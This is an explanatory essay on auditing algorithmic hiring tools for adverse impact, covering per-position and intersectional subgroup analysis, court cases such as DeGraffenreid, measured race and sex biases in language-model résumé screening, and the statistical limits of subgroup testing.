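Bommasani and colleagues found the same problem in real hiring. They obtained data on 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications and supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

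Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. The vendor built a model for a client using the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of suitable people, and random profiles from its database as examples of unsuitable ones. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so an employer was unlikely to consider anyone the model had not recommended.

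Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which comfortably passes the test. Researchers at pymetrics had reported a similar result in 2023. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position.

| | Selection rate, all positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction for multiple tests | Adverse impact after correction |
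|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After correction, 82 of the 772 positions tested (10.62%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers left out the rest of the 1,746 positions because too few of their applicants had stated their race. Black applicants submitted 25.87% of their applications (39,986) to these 82 positions, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. That implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with less than six in the combined figures.

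Asian applicants faced adverse impact at a smaller share of positions, but they submitted many more applications. The affected positions received 115,317 applications from them, 14.74% of their total.

Sorting the positions by type of work did not reveal the problem either. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, even though 16.7% of the individual positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only category in which a combined ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below that threshold.

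### How far to trust the figure of 10.62%

The correction is needed because running many tests will produce some false alarms. A result that chance produces 5% of the time would turn up about 39 times in 772 tests. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the tests from lowest to highest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large). It finds the last test whose p-value is below 5% × (its rank / the number of tests), then counts that test and every test ranked ahead of it. With 772 tests, the threshold for the hundredth is about 0.65%. The procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the counted results to about 5%, or roughly four of the 82 positions.

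The uncorrected figure of 17.6% is also useful. Bommasani and colleagues note that an agency may choose a few employers to investigate, and a result that could be due to chance may still justify a closer look.

Missing data are a bigger weakness. About 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as belonging to any of the four groups, often because the employer had not allowed pymetrics to ask, and the researchers did not try to guess anyone's race. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, since they could not count affected applicants who left the question blank or test positions with too few answers. The true number of affected positions is therefore probably higher than 82. The percentage could be too high or too low, because employers that collected data on race may differ from those that did not.

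The data are also four to eight years old and concern game-based tests from one company, which another firm acquired in August 2022. They are weak evidence about the language models that now read résumés. But they come from decisions about real applicants, which outside researchers rarely get to examine.

These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before release. In a study the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they can't explain the gaps. The applicants may have differed from the people in the training data. Similarly, a correction to Amsterdam's welfare model worked on past cases but failed on new ones.

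None of this proves that the employers broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory tool would have served the employers equally well. Their main recommendation is that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact for each position. But each test then includes fewer people, and more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test Black applicants' results.

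### Applicants rejected everywhere

Auditing each position separately would still not show whether the same people keep being rejected. When many employers use one vendor, an applicant who does badly on its tests may be rejected by all of them. The company stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, and employers sometimes shared a model.

Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations.

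Bommasani and colleagues also asked the company to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But people apply to only a few jobs. In a simulation where applicants applied more widely, to positions that attracted similar people, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

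The researchers suggest that this pattern may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies, where the number of total rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited because the invented résumés were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so several human recruiters might independently reject the same weak candidate. The data show that rejections clustered on the same people, but not how much of that clustering was undeserved.

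### Where US enforcement stands

An impact ratio below 0.8 has less effect on federal enforcement than it did two years ago. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that include disparate-impact liability, and to reassess pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on that liability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped disparate-impact liability from their own enforcement work.

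The Office of Legal Counsel aimed its June 2026 opinion partly at the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. The opinion would also make cases easier for employers to defend. The National Women's Law Center (2026) explains that an employer might prove business necessity by showing that a practice predicts who will do the job well. The Justice Department says that under the new reading, the employer need only show that the practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. An employer that screens people with online games would find this standard much easier to meet, since it might not need evidence that the games predict performance.

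The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. It also voted 2–1 that day to end the EEO-1 reports, which it had collected since 1966. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) explains that investigators often consulted these reports first when deciding whether an employer deserved attention. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups, and that the agency can still subpoena figures when it needs them. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said it would make discrimination harder to prove. The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not have shown a screening tool's selection rates. But New York City defines its audit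 categories by reference to the EEO-1 form, so it may now have to list the categories in its own rules.

Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress put it there, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. Employers still risk private and state claims, which gives them a reason to keep auditing. But labour economists told Bloomberg Government that in recent years fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of their employment practices. One of them, Sama Agrawal, had seen growing interest in analyses that combine race, gender and age, from employers who wanted to know whether their practices disadvantaged White men.

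## Subgroups that are disadvantaged only in combination

Auditing each job separately is not enough if the auditor compares only one attribute at a time. Suppose 400 people apply for the same job, 100 from each of four subgroups, and a screening tool selects 200 of them.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
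| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The impact ratio is 1.0 by race and 1.0 by sex, but the tool selects 40% of White women and of Black men, compared with 60% of White men and of Black women. The ratio between those rates is 0.67 and z is 2.8, so an auditor who compared the four subgroups would find adverse impact. The averages by race and sex hide the gap because each combines a subgroup selected at 40% with one selected at 60%. Averages over several jobs can hide a gap in the same way.

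*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) describes an extreme case in which all Black men and White women pass and all Black women and White men fail. Half of each race and half of each sex still pass. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party.

### A lawsuit that fell between race and sex

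US courts faced this problem long before machine learning. Five Black women sued General Motors after losing their jobs in a recession, when the company laid off its newest workers first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoff. The women argued that laying off workers by seniority prolonged the effects of the earlier exclusion.

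In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a federal district court in Missouri refused to let the plaintiffs sue as Black women. The court saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority rule to prolong, because General Motors had hired women for years before 1964, although those women were White. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended merging it with another race case against the company. When the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim, the court replied that Congress had not meant to create a special class of Black women, and that combining the law's protections would give them a "super-remedy". It also feared that allowing one combination would lead to claims based on every other.

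The women would probably have lost their case over the layoffs anyway. In 1977 an appeals court upheld that part of the ruling for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just decided that Title VII permits neutral seniority systems even when they prolong the effects of discrimination from before the Act.

The law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality", made the case famous. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), she argued that the court had defined sex discrimination by what happened to White women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men. The law therefore protected Black women only when their experience matched that of one of those groups. She found no court that had rejected a White man's claim of reverse discrimination on the same grounds, although such a claim also combines race and sex. If an employer turns away White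 men but hires White women and Black men, neither race alone nor sex alone explains the decision.

Other courts disagreed with the Missouri ruling, and in 1980 a federal appeals court held in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* that Title VII does protect Black women. Crenshaw thought even sympathetic courts treated their claims as departures from a standard case.

Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one direction or several can injure someone. A Black woman may suffer the same discrimination as White women, the same as Black men, or both. An employer may also treat Black women in a way it treats neither White women nor Black men, which Crenshaw described as "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

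### Disadvantages that add up and disadvantages that do not

Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, turn the last of these distinctions into a formula. With s as the selection rate of each subgroup, the combination effect is

s(Black women) − s(White women) − s(Black men) + s(White men)

If the result is zero, the gap between Black women and White men equals the race gap among men plus the sex gap among White applicants. Any other result means that being both Black and a woman makes a difference beyond those two gaps. The following table compares three tools, each used on 100 applicants from every subgroup.

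| | Disadvantages add up | Only Black women lose | Gains and losses cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men selected | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| White women selected | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Black men selected | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Black women selected | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Impact ratio by race | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Impact ratio by sex | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Lowest subgroup rate divided by highest | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
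| Combination effect | 0 | −20 points | +40 points |

All three tools pass the four-fifths rule by race and by sex, but fail it when the auditor compares subgroups. Only the tool from the opening example, in the right-hand column, has no gap at all by race or by sex alone. This requires a coincidence, because its higher selection rates for Black women and White men must exactly offset its lower rates for Black men and White women. The results in the other two columns don't depend on such a coincidence, so single-attribute audits will more often understate a subgroup's disadvantage than miss it altogether.

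Which remedy works depends on the cause of the gap. Suppose an employer closes the average gaps by raising the selection rate of all Black applicants by 10 points and that of all women by 10 points. In the left-hand column, this brings every subgroup to 60%. In the middle column, it brings Black women to 60% but White women and Black men to 70%. The averages by race and by sex are now equal, but Black women are still 10 points behind White women and Black men. Hans de Zwart warned Amsterdam of a similar outcome for migrant women if the city corrected its welfare model by migration background alone.

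Ghosh and colleagues propose comparing the worst-treated subgroup with the best-treated one, as in the table's second-to-last row. This comparison detects the disparity in all three columns but produces the same result for each, so an employer can't use it to tell which kind of disadvantage to correct. Kanubala and Valera found the same weakness in other common measures. They created five sets of 10,000 fictional loan applicants, each with a known pattern of bias, and calculated several measures of subgroup disparity. The measures rose as either kind of bias grew stronger, and they were higher for disadvantages that added up than for one that existed only in combination.

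The comparison is not clear-cut. They define purely intersectional discrimination as cases where race and sex have no effect on their own, as in the right-hand column. But they simulated it by changing the treatment of a single subgroup, which also moves the averages, as in the middle column. They also drew each dataset only once and chose the strength of each bias themselves, so the higher readings may partly reflect those choices. It is safer to conclude that the measures can't separate the two kinds of discrimination than that they are bad at detecting one of them.

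Real cases are also hard to classify. Kanubala and Valera cite a study of job applications in which women with Turkish names got fewer interview invitations than women with German-sounding names, and fewer still if they wore a headscarf. They present this as intersectional discrimination, but by their own definitions it is not purely intersectional, because a Turkish name was already a disadvantage without the headscarf.

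Whether an analysis finds a combination effect can depend on whether the analyst divides selection rates or subtracts them. Suppose a tool selects 80% of White men, 40% of White women, 40% of Black men and 20% of Black women. In ratios, being Black halves an applicant's chances and so does being a woman, which fully accounts for the 20% rate for Black women. In percentage points, each disadvantage subtracts 40, which predicts a rate of 0% for Black women. Their actual rate is 20%, so the combination effect is +20 points, as if being both Black and a woman offered some protection. Black women have the lowest chance of selection on either scale, and an auditor looking for harm needs to know that before debating which scale is right.

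### Gender Shades

The best-known intersectional finding in machine learning comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the programs did substantially better on men than on women, and did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying about 30% of them.

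*A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) describes *Gender Shades* as an illustration of systems that could appear fair when tested by gender or race separately. That description fits the invented tables better than *Gender Shades*, where a test by sex alone would have found a gap but understated the problem for darker-skinned women. If half the women in a test had darker skin, and a program misclassified 30% of them and 6% of the others, the error rate for all women would be 18%.

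The study measured products from 2018 or earlier, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about the face-recognition systems that police or airports use today. The study's lasting influence was on research methods. Mirsch and colleagues credit it with leading some researchers to compare subgroups instead of single attributes.

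### A language model that marked down Black men

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, applied that method to hiring. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real distributions. They also gave each résumé a random name that suggested the applicant's sex and whether the applicant was Black or White. GPT-3.5 then scored every résumé from 0 to 100. Because the names were assigned at random, qualifications should have been equal on average across the four subgroups, and any consistent difference in scores had to come from the names.

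| Comparison | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Women with men | +0.452 |
| Black with White applicants | −0.074 (could be chance) |
| Women and Black men together with White men | +0.099 |
| White women with White men | +0.223 |
| Black women with White men | +0.379 |
| Black men with White men | −0.303 |

Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men, but Black women scored 0.156 points higher than White women. A test of race alone would have averaged these opposite gaps and found one only a quarter of the size of the gap among men. That average gap was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A test of sex alone would have shown only that the model favoured women. An employer that put women and Black men into one protected category would have concluded that the model slightly favoured that group.

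The effects of race and sex on the scores are not additive either. If they were, Black women would have scored 0.223 − 0.303 = −0.08, slightly below White men. Instead, they got the highest scores of all, and the combination effect is +0.46 points.

Score differences of less than half a point out of 100 can change who gets hired. An and colleagues considered an employer that hires everyone with a score of 80 or more, about 35% of applicants. Compared with White men, Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher, White women's 1.4 points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower. By these figures, the employer would hire about 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women, an impact ratio of 0.91. The model would therefore pass the four-fifths rule even in an audit of all four subgroups. The bias was clearly measurable in 361,000 résumés but far smaller than the gaps in the invented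 examples.

The pattern held when the researchers repeatedly analysed a random fifth of the résumés, and when they gave the model a full job advertisement instead of a job title, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. The model marked Black men down less, and favoured women more, when the résumés came from California and New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive, because five states are too few to show that politics explains it. The résumés were also simpler than real ones, and the results may not carry over to senior jobs.

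For the version published in 2025, An and colleagues also tested other models, including GPT-4o. Their VoxDev summary, *AI in hiring*, reports that leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. But when Gao and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether to offer interviews, it favoured men.

### Whether Black men always fare worst

Other tests of résumé screening also found that Black men were particularly disadvantaged, even where the models favoured men overall instead of women. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, examined models that convert texts into lists of numbers, which can be used to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. According to the University of Washington, where the researchers worked, the models favoured names associated with White people 85% of the time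 and names associated with women only 11% of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, report that the discrimination was significant "especially for Black men". Someone who saw only the averages for race and sex would have expected Black women to fare worst, since the models disfavoured both Black people and women. In An and colleagues' test, by contrast, the averages correctly indicated that Black men were disadvantaged but greatly understated the gap.

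In another test, comparing results by race alone was enough to find the problem. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small models play job seekers of different races and sexes and rate their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements used exclusionary wording, the average rating was 6.80 for Black women and 6.78 for Black men, the lowest for any racial group. Men and women of the same race never differed by more than 0.16 points, and a statistical test showed no sign that sex changed the effect of race. With 120 ratings in each condition, the researchers could have missed a small interaction between race and sex, but not one as large as the effect of race.

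Which groups are favored or disadvantaged also depends on the model and the job. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés carrying men's, women's, Black, Hispanic or White names with identical résumés that had no name. For an underqualified applicant, one Gemini model gave lower scores to the named versions, whatever group the name suggested, while a ChatGPT model gave higher scores only to Black names. A DeepSeek model raised its scores only for women's names, and only on a human-resources résumé. An auditor who checks only the subgroup an earlier study found at risk could easily miss the one a new model disadvantages.

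### What subgroup statistics leave out

Some scholars object that counting outcomes for ever smaller subgroups misunderstands intersectionality. They argue that Crenshaw was writing about how institutions distribute power, which a table of selection rates reduces to a set of labels. In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) summarise three complaints by the philosopher Youjin Kong: that treating race and gender as attributes distracts from racism and sexism, that it gives no principled way to decide which combinations to measure, and that it covers only who gets what, not matters such as who makes the rules.

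Vethman and colleagues use *Gender Shades* as their main example. A developer who takes the narrow view will try to make the error rates equal. Vethman and colleagues would also look at how the training images were labelled and whether police use the system for mass surveillance. They doubt that a Black woman stopped because of racial profiling would care much about more equal error rates if she had little opportunity to contest a mistake. Greater accuracy could even increase the harm by encouraging the police to use the system more.

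Equal rates can also hide unequal consequences. Mirsch and colleagues repeat the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann's example of a refused loan, which is an inconvenience for one applicant and a disaster for another who faces several kinds of disadvantage. They argue that developers should sometimes decide not to deploy a system at all, an option they would miss if they only compared subgroups.

These critics are right that equal figures don't make a system just, and that measuring a gap doesn't explain its cause, but their objection is much weaker as a reason not to measure. Kanubala and Valera share many of the critics' concerns but still call the existing measures valuable, provided that auditors add methods that can separate the effects of race, sex and their combination. Measurement can also correct analysts' expectations. Someone reasoning only from the history of racism and sexism would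 probably have predicted that language models would treat Black women worst, but An and colleagues found that the model marked down Black men instead.

Crenshaw's own argument relied on counting. The complaint against General Motors rested on the number of Black women it had hired before 1964. In another case she discussed, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the plaintiff lost partly because she lacked suitable figures. Moore, a Black woman, alleged discrimination in promotions. White men held at least 70% of the first-level supervisory jobs, White women no more than 3.3% and Black women no more than 2.2%. The court would not let Moore represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she could not use the figures for women as a whole. For Black women alone, two more promotions would have brought their share of supervisory jobs up to the expected level, and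 the court decided that this shortfall was too small to establish a case.

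## Why auditors cannot check every combination

When auditors divide people into subgroups, each attribute they add creates more subgroups to compare and leaves fewer people in each. The plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* had the same problem with small numbers.

### Counting the subgroups

Suppose an employer records ten yes-or-no attributes for each applicant, such as whether the person is a woman, is over 50 or has a disability. To define a group, an auditor can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer for each attribute, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. One of them ignores every attribute and so covers all applicants, which leaves 59,048 groups. Only 1,024 of these (2¹⁰) fix all ten attributes.

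An attribute with more values adds more groups. New York City's two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 3 × 8 − 1 = 23 groups. Adding five age bands would raise the number to 143, and then adding a yes-or-no question about disability would raise it to 431.

A computer can calculate 59,048 selection rates quickly, but 40 yes-or-no attributes would define about 12 billion billion groups. An auditor also cannot demand fairness for every conceivable group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) points out that the people a model gets wrong are also a group, with an error rate of 100%. Before looking at the results, the auditor therefore has to decide which kinds of group to consider.

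The groups also shrink quickly. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly over the 1,024 full combinations, each would contain about ten people, and real populations are far from even. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) uses a US census dataset of 32,000 people, over 85% of them White. The smallest minorities in it number only in the hundreds, even before anyone divides them by sex or age.

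### How many people a comparison needs

The number of people needed in each of two equally large groups is roughly

n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

where s₁ and s₂ are the true selection rates. The factor 7.85 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, a chance that statisticians call power. To tell a selection rate of 40% from one of 50%, an auditor needs 385 people per group. A gap between 30% and 50% takes only 91, but one between 45% and 50% takes about 1,560. The average position in Bommasani and colleagues' hiring data drew 2,404 applications, enough for six groups of 385.

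Comparing error rates takes even more people. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN*, a study of audits for medical risk models, that only patients who have the disease count towards the share of cases a model misses. If 20% of patients have it, an auditor needs 1,925 patients per group to get 385 who do.

Some groups are so small that no result could establish bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these limits for a test at the 5% level. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten before the test finds a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, and the tool must reject all of them. At that rate, an unbiased tool would reject everyone in a group of 20 about 12% of the time, so that result could easily be due to chance.

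### What many tests do to the evidence

An auditor who tests 80 fairly treated subgroups at the 5% level should expect about four false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 98%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. But a stricter test misses more real gaps. The table shows the effect for selection rates of 40% and 50%.

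| Number of tests | People needed per group for 80% power | Chance of detecting the gap with 385 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 80% |
| 80 | 890 | 27% |
| 59,048 | 1,630 | 2% |

With 80 tests, auditors who apply the correction miss nearly three in four of the real gaps in groups of 385. They miss fewer with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Bommasani and colleagues used, because it allows a small share of false alarms. Still, the number of tests is the smaller of the two obstacles. Auditors need about four times as many people per group to run 59,048 tests instead of one, or to detect a gap of five points instead of ten. An employer with groups of ten people has too few for even one test.

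A bias test that ignores chance can give unreliable results. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test cases 20 times. A simple rule that flags any gap above ten percentage points flagged one small subgroup in about half of the splits. Their own test, which accounts for group size, gave the same result every time. In the census data, the simple rule also missed a gap of less than ten points in a large group, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

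An audit that finds no disparity is harder to interpret than one that finds a disparity. Roy and colleagues list three explanations for finding none: the disparity is absent, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The audit's output looks the same in all three cases. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) treats an audit as many tests, which can aim either to flag groups with unacceptable error rates or to certify that there are no such groups. Certifying is harder because it requires enough people in each group to rule out a serious gap.

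### An auditor and a learner

Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem instead of checking groups one by one. They train a program to predict the model's decision from each person's protected attributes alone. If the program does clearly better than always guessing the more common decision, the rule it has learned defines a group that the model treats differently.

They then use the search to correct the model. Two programs, the Learner and the Auditor, take turns:

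1. The Learner fits the most accurate model it can.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation.
3. If the violation exceeds a set limit, the Auditor adds a penalty for that subgroup to the quantity the Learner minimises.
4. The Learner fits a new model that takes account of all the penalties so far, and the Auditor searches again.

The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. If both programs solve their tasks perfectly, this mixture comes as close as the developer likes to the most accurate mixture that keeps every subgroup within the limit. But Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method always solves the Auditor's task, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. In practice, the programs use approximations, so a search that finds no badly treated subgroup doesn't prove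 that none exists.

The method also protects small groups poorly. It measures a violation by multiplying the group's share of the population by the size of the gap. A 40-point gap for 1% of the population therefore counts the same as a two-point gap for 20%, and a limit of 0.005 would permit a 50-point gap against the smaller group. Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting as statistically necessary because the rates of tiny groups are too uncertain to enforce. Ferrara and colleagues repeat the objection that it may leave small groups unprotected however badly a model treats them. Both points are right, and no weighting can make up for the lack of data on small groups.

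Kearns and colleagues tried a simpler version on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had the highest rates of violent crime. The protected groups were defined by 18 attributes, mostly about race. The most accurate model was wrong about 12% of communities, and its largest violation was 0.025. Removing every violation the Auditor could find raised the error to 21%, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. They measured all this on the same data they had used for fitting. The results therefore don't show whether the correction would hold in new communities, and Amsterdam's correction did not hold on new applications.

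### Calibration for every group on a list

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) start from calibration, a criterion that reduces accuracy by almost nothing. They consider a lender that gives every member of a poor community the same low score. The score may be calibrated for the community as a whole, because few of its members repay, but it harms the members who would repay. They propose multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a long list, including groups that overlap.

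The algorithm can start with any model. It looks for a group whose members with a given score have the predicted property more or less often than that score indicates. Suppose 200 women over 50 have a score of 0.30, but 90 of them (45%) have the property. The algorithm changes their scores to 0.45. That may upset the calibration of another group, such as women as a whole, so it repeats the process until every group on the list is within a set tolerance. The process has to end, because each correction reduces the average squared error, which can't fall below zero. Among the 200 women, the average squared error falls by 0.15² = 0.0225.

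Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the corrected model is at most slightly less accurate than the original by this measure, but correcting it takes data and computing time. The number of groups on the list hardly affects how many past cases the algorithm needs. The size of the smallest group matters more, and halving it multiplies their bound on the number of cases by 2.8. In the worst case, the computing time also grows with the length of the list.

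Greater precision also requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established how much data the best possible method needs. When the list of groups is long, halving the permitted error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The known bound for the original algorithm rises 128-fold when error is measured the same way. The known methods reach the new limit by randomising some of the scores, which a lender might struggle to explain to an applicant. The error measure also weights each group's error by the group's size, so a small group can still have badly wrong scores.

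Multicalibration doesn't equalise false positive rates between groups with different base rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think it shouldn't. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering their predicted risk to even out the errors would mislead them. A more serious weakness is that the method relies on the labels being correct. A hospital score trained to predict cost could do so accurately for every subgroup on the list and still overlook sick Black patients.

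### Scanning for the most significant subgroup

Some auditors only want to know where a problem lies. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, designed the Conditional Bias Scan for them. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a fairness criterion, such as equal false positive rates.
2. The program estimates what result each member of the class would have had if membership made no difference. It bases the estimate on people outside the class, giving more weight to those who resemble its members.
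3. It searches for the subgroup whose actual results differ most from those estimates. Starting from a random subgroup, it changes one attribute at a time, keeps the set of values that fits best, and stops when no change helps. It then restarts from other random subgroups.
4. It compares the winning subgroup with the winners of the same search on data in which class membership makes no difference. This corrects for the number of subgroups searched, since chance had the same opportunities to produce an extreme result there.

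A mathematical shortcut makes the third step fast. For an attribute with seven values, the program needs to examine only seven of the 127 possible sets of values to find the best one.

Boxer and colleagues planted biases in 100 partly artificial datasets based on COMPAS records. Their scan located the affected subgroup more accurately than Kearns and colleagues' auditor did. The advantage largely disappeared when the bias covered the whole protected class, so that no search for subgroups was needed.

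On the real COMPAS scores, the scan flagged Black men. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the false positive rate was 44% for Black men and 19% for other men, a gap of 25 percentage points. The rate was 42% for all Black defendants and 20% for everyone else, a gap of 22 points. Looking at race and sex together therefore added three points to the gap found by race alone.

A result about age was less predictable. COMPAS scores were calibrated for defendants under 25 as a group and for those over 25 as a group. But among men with five or fewer earlier offences, the older ones reoffended less often than younger ones with similar scores. An auditor who compared only the two age groups would have missed this. In the published paper, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2026) also report statistically significant intersectional biases in a model trained on German credit data.

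The scan has no built-in correction, and its estimates are only as good as the models behind them. It can also stop at a subgroup that is not the worst affected. Because it ranks subgroups by the strength of the evidence, a large group with a moderate gap can outrank a small one with a severe gap, and an auditor who stops at the top result may miss the smaller group.

### Pooled estimates and invented cases

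Analysts can make the figures for small groups more stable by borrowing information from everyone else. The simplest pooled estimate in Morina and colleagues' paper is

estimated selection rate = (number selected + a) / (number of applicants + a + b)

Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants but only two of the ten in one subgroup. Setting a and b to 5 has the same effect as adding ten imaginary applicants to the subgroup, five of them selected, so the estimate is 7 / 20 = 35% rather than the observed 20%. If the tool had selected 200 out of 1,000, the estimate would be 20.3%, because ten extra applicants barely change the rate of a large group.

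Pooling prevents extreme estimates but can hide bias. If the tool does select only 20% of people in the small subgroup, the formula has reduced the estimated gap from 30 points to 15. Morina and colleagues warn that large values of a and b distort the estimate, while small ones leave it unstable. They also recommend methods that give a range instead of a single figure.

Auditors can also pool data by predicting a subgroup's rate from the averages for race and for sex. This works when the disadvantages add together. When gains and losses cancel out in the averages, the method predicts the same rate for every subgroup and hides the gap the auditor is looking for.

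*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. A 15-point gap with a 10-point margin of error counts as 5 points, and the same gap with a 20-point margin counts as zero. A zero can mean either that the gap is small or that the group is too small to tell, and in the second case an auditor should report the result as unresolved. The paper also describes a training method that gives little weight to uncertain gaps, so that models don't lose accuracy by correcting for noise. This is sensible for the developer, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection.

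A tester with access to the model can make up for the shortage of people by inventing cases. An and colleagues produced about 90,000 résumés for each of four subgroups. In *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Bin, Choi and colleagues apply the idea to models that interpret images. They generate pictures of people with scarce combinations of attributes and choose the combinations systematically instead of trying them all. For ten yes-or-no attributes, six well-chosen profiles can include every pair of values. But six profiles could miss a bias that appears only when three attributes combine, and invented cases contain only the signs of identity that the tester thought to include.

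### When the attributes are missing

An auditor comparing real people has to know which groups each person belongs to. Many people decline to say, and many employers never ask, as Bommasani and colleagues found. Checking combinations makes the problem worse because the auditor needs several answers from each person. If 80% of applicants answer each of three questions, and answering one doesn't affect whether they answer the others, only 51% answer all three. With ten questions, only 11% answer them all. People who expect discrimination may also be less willing to answer, in which case the remaining records understate discrimination.

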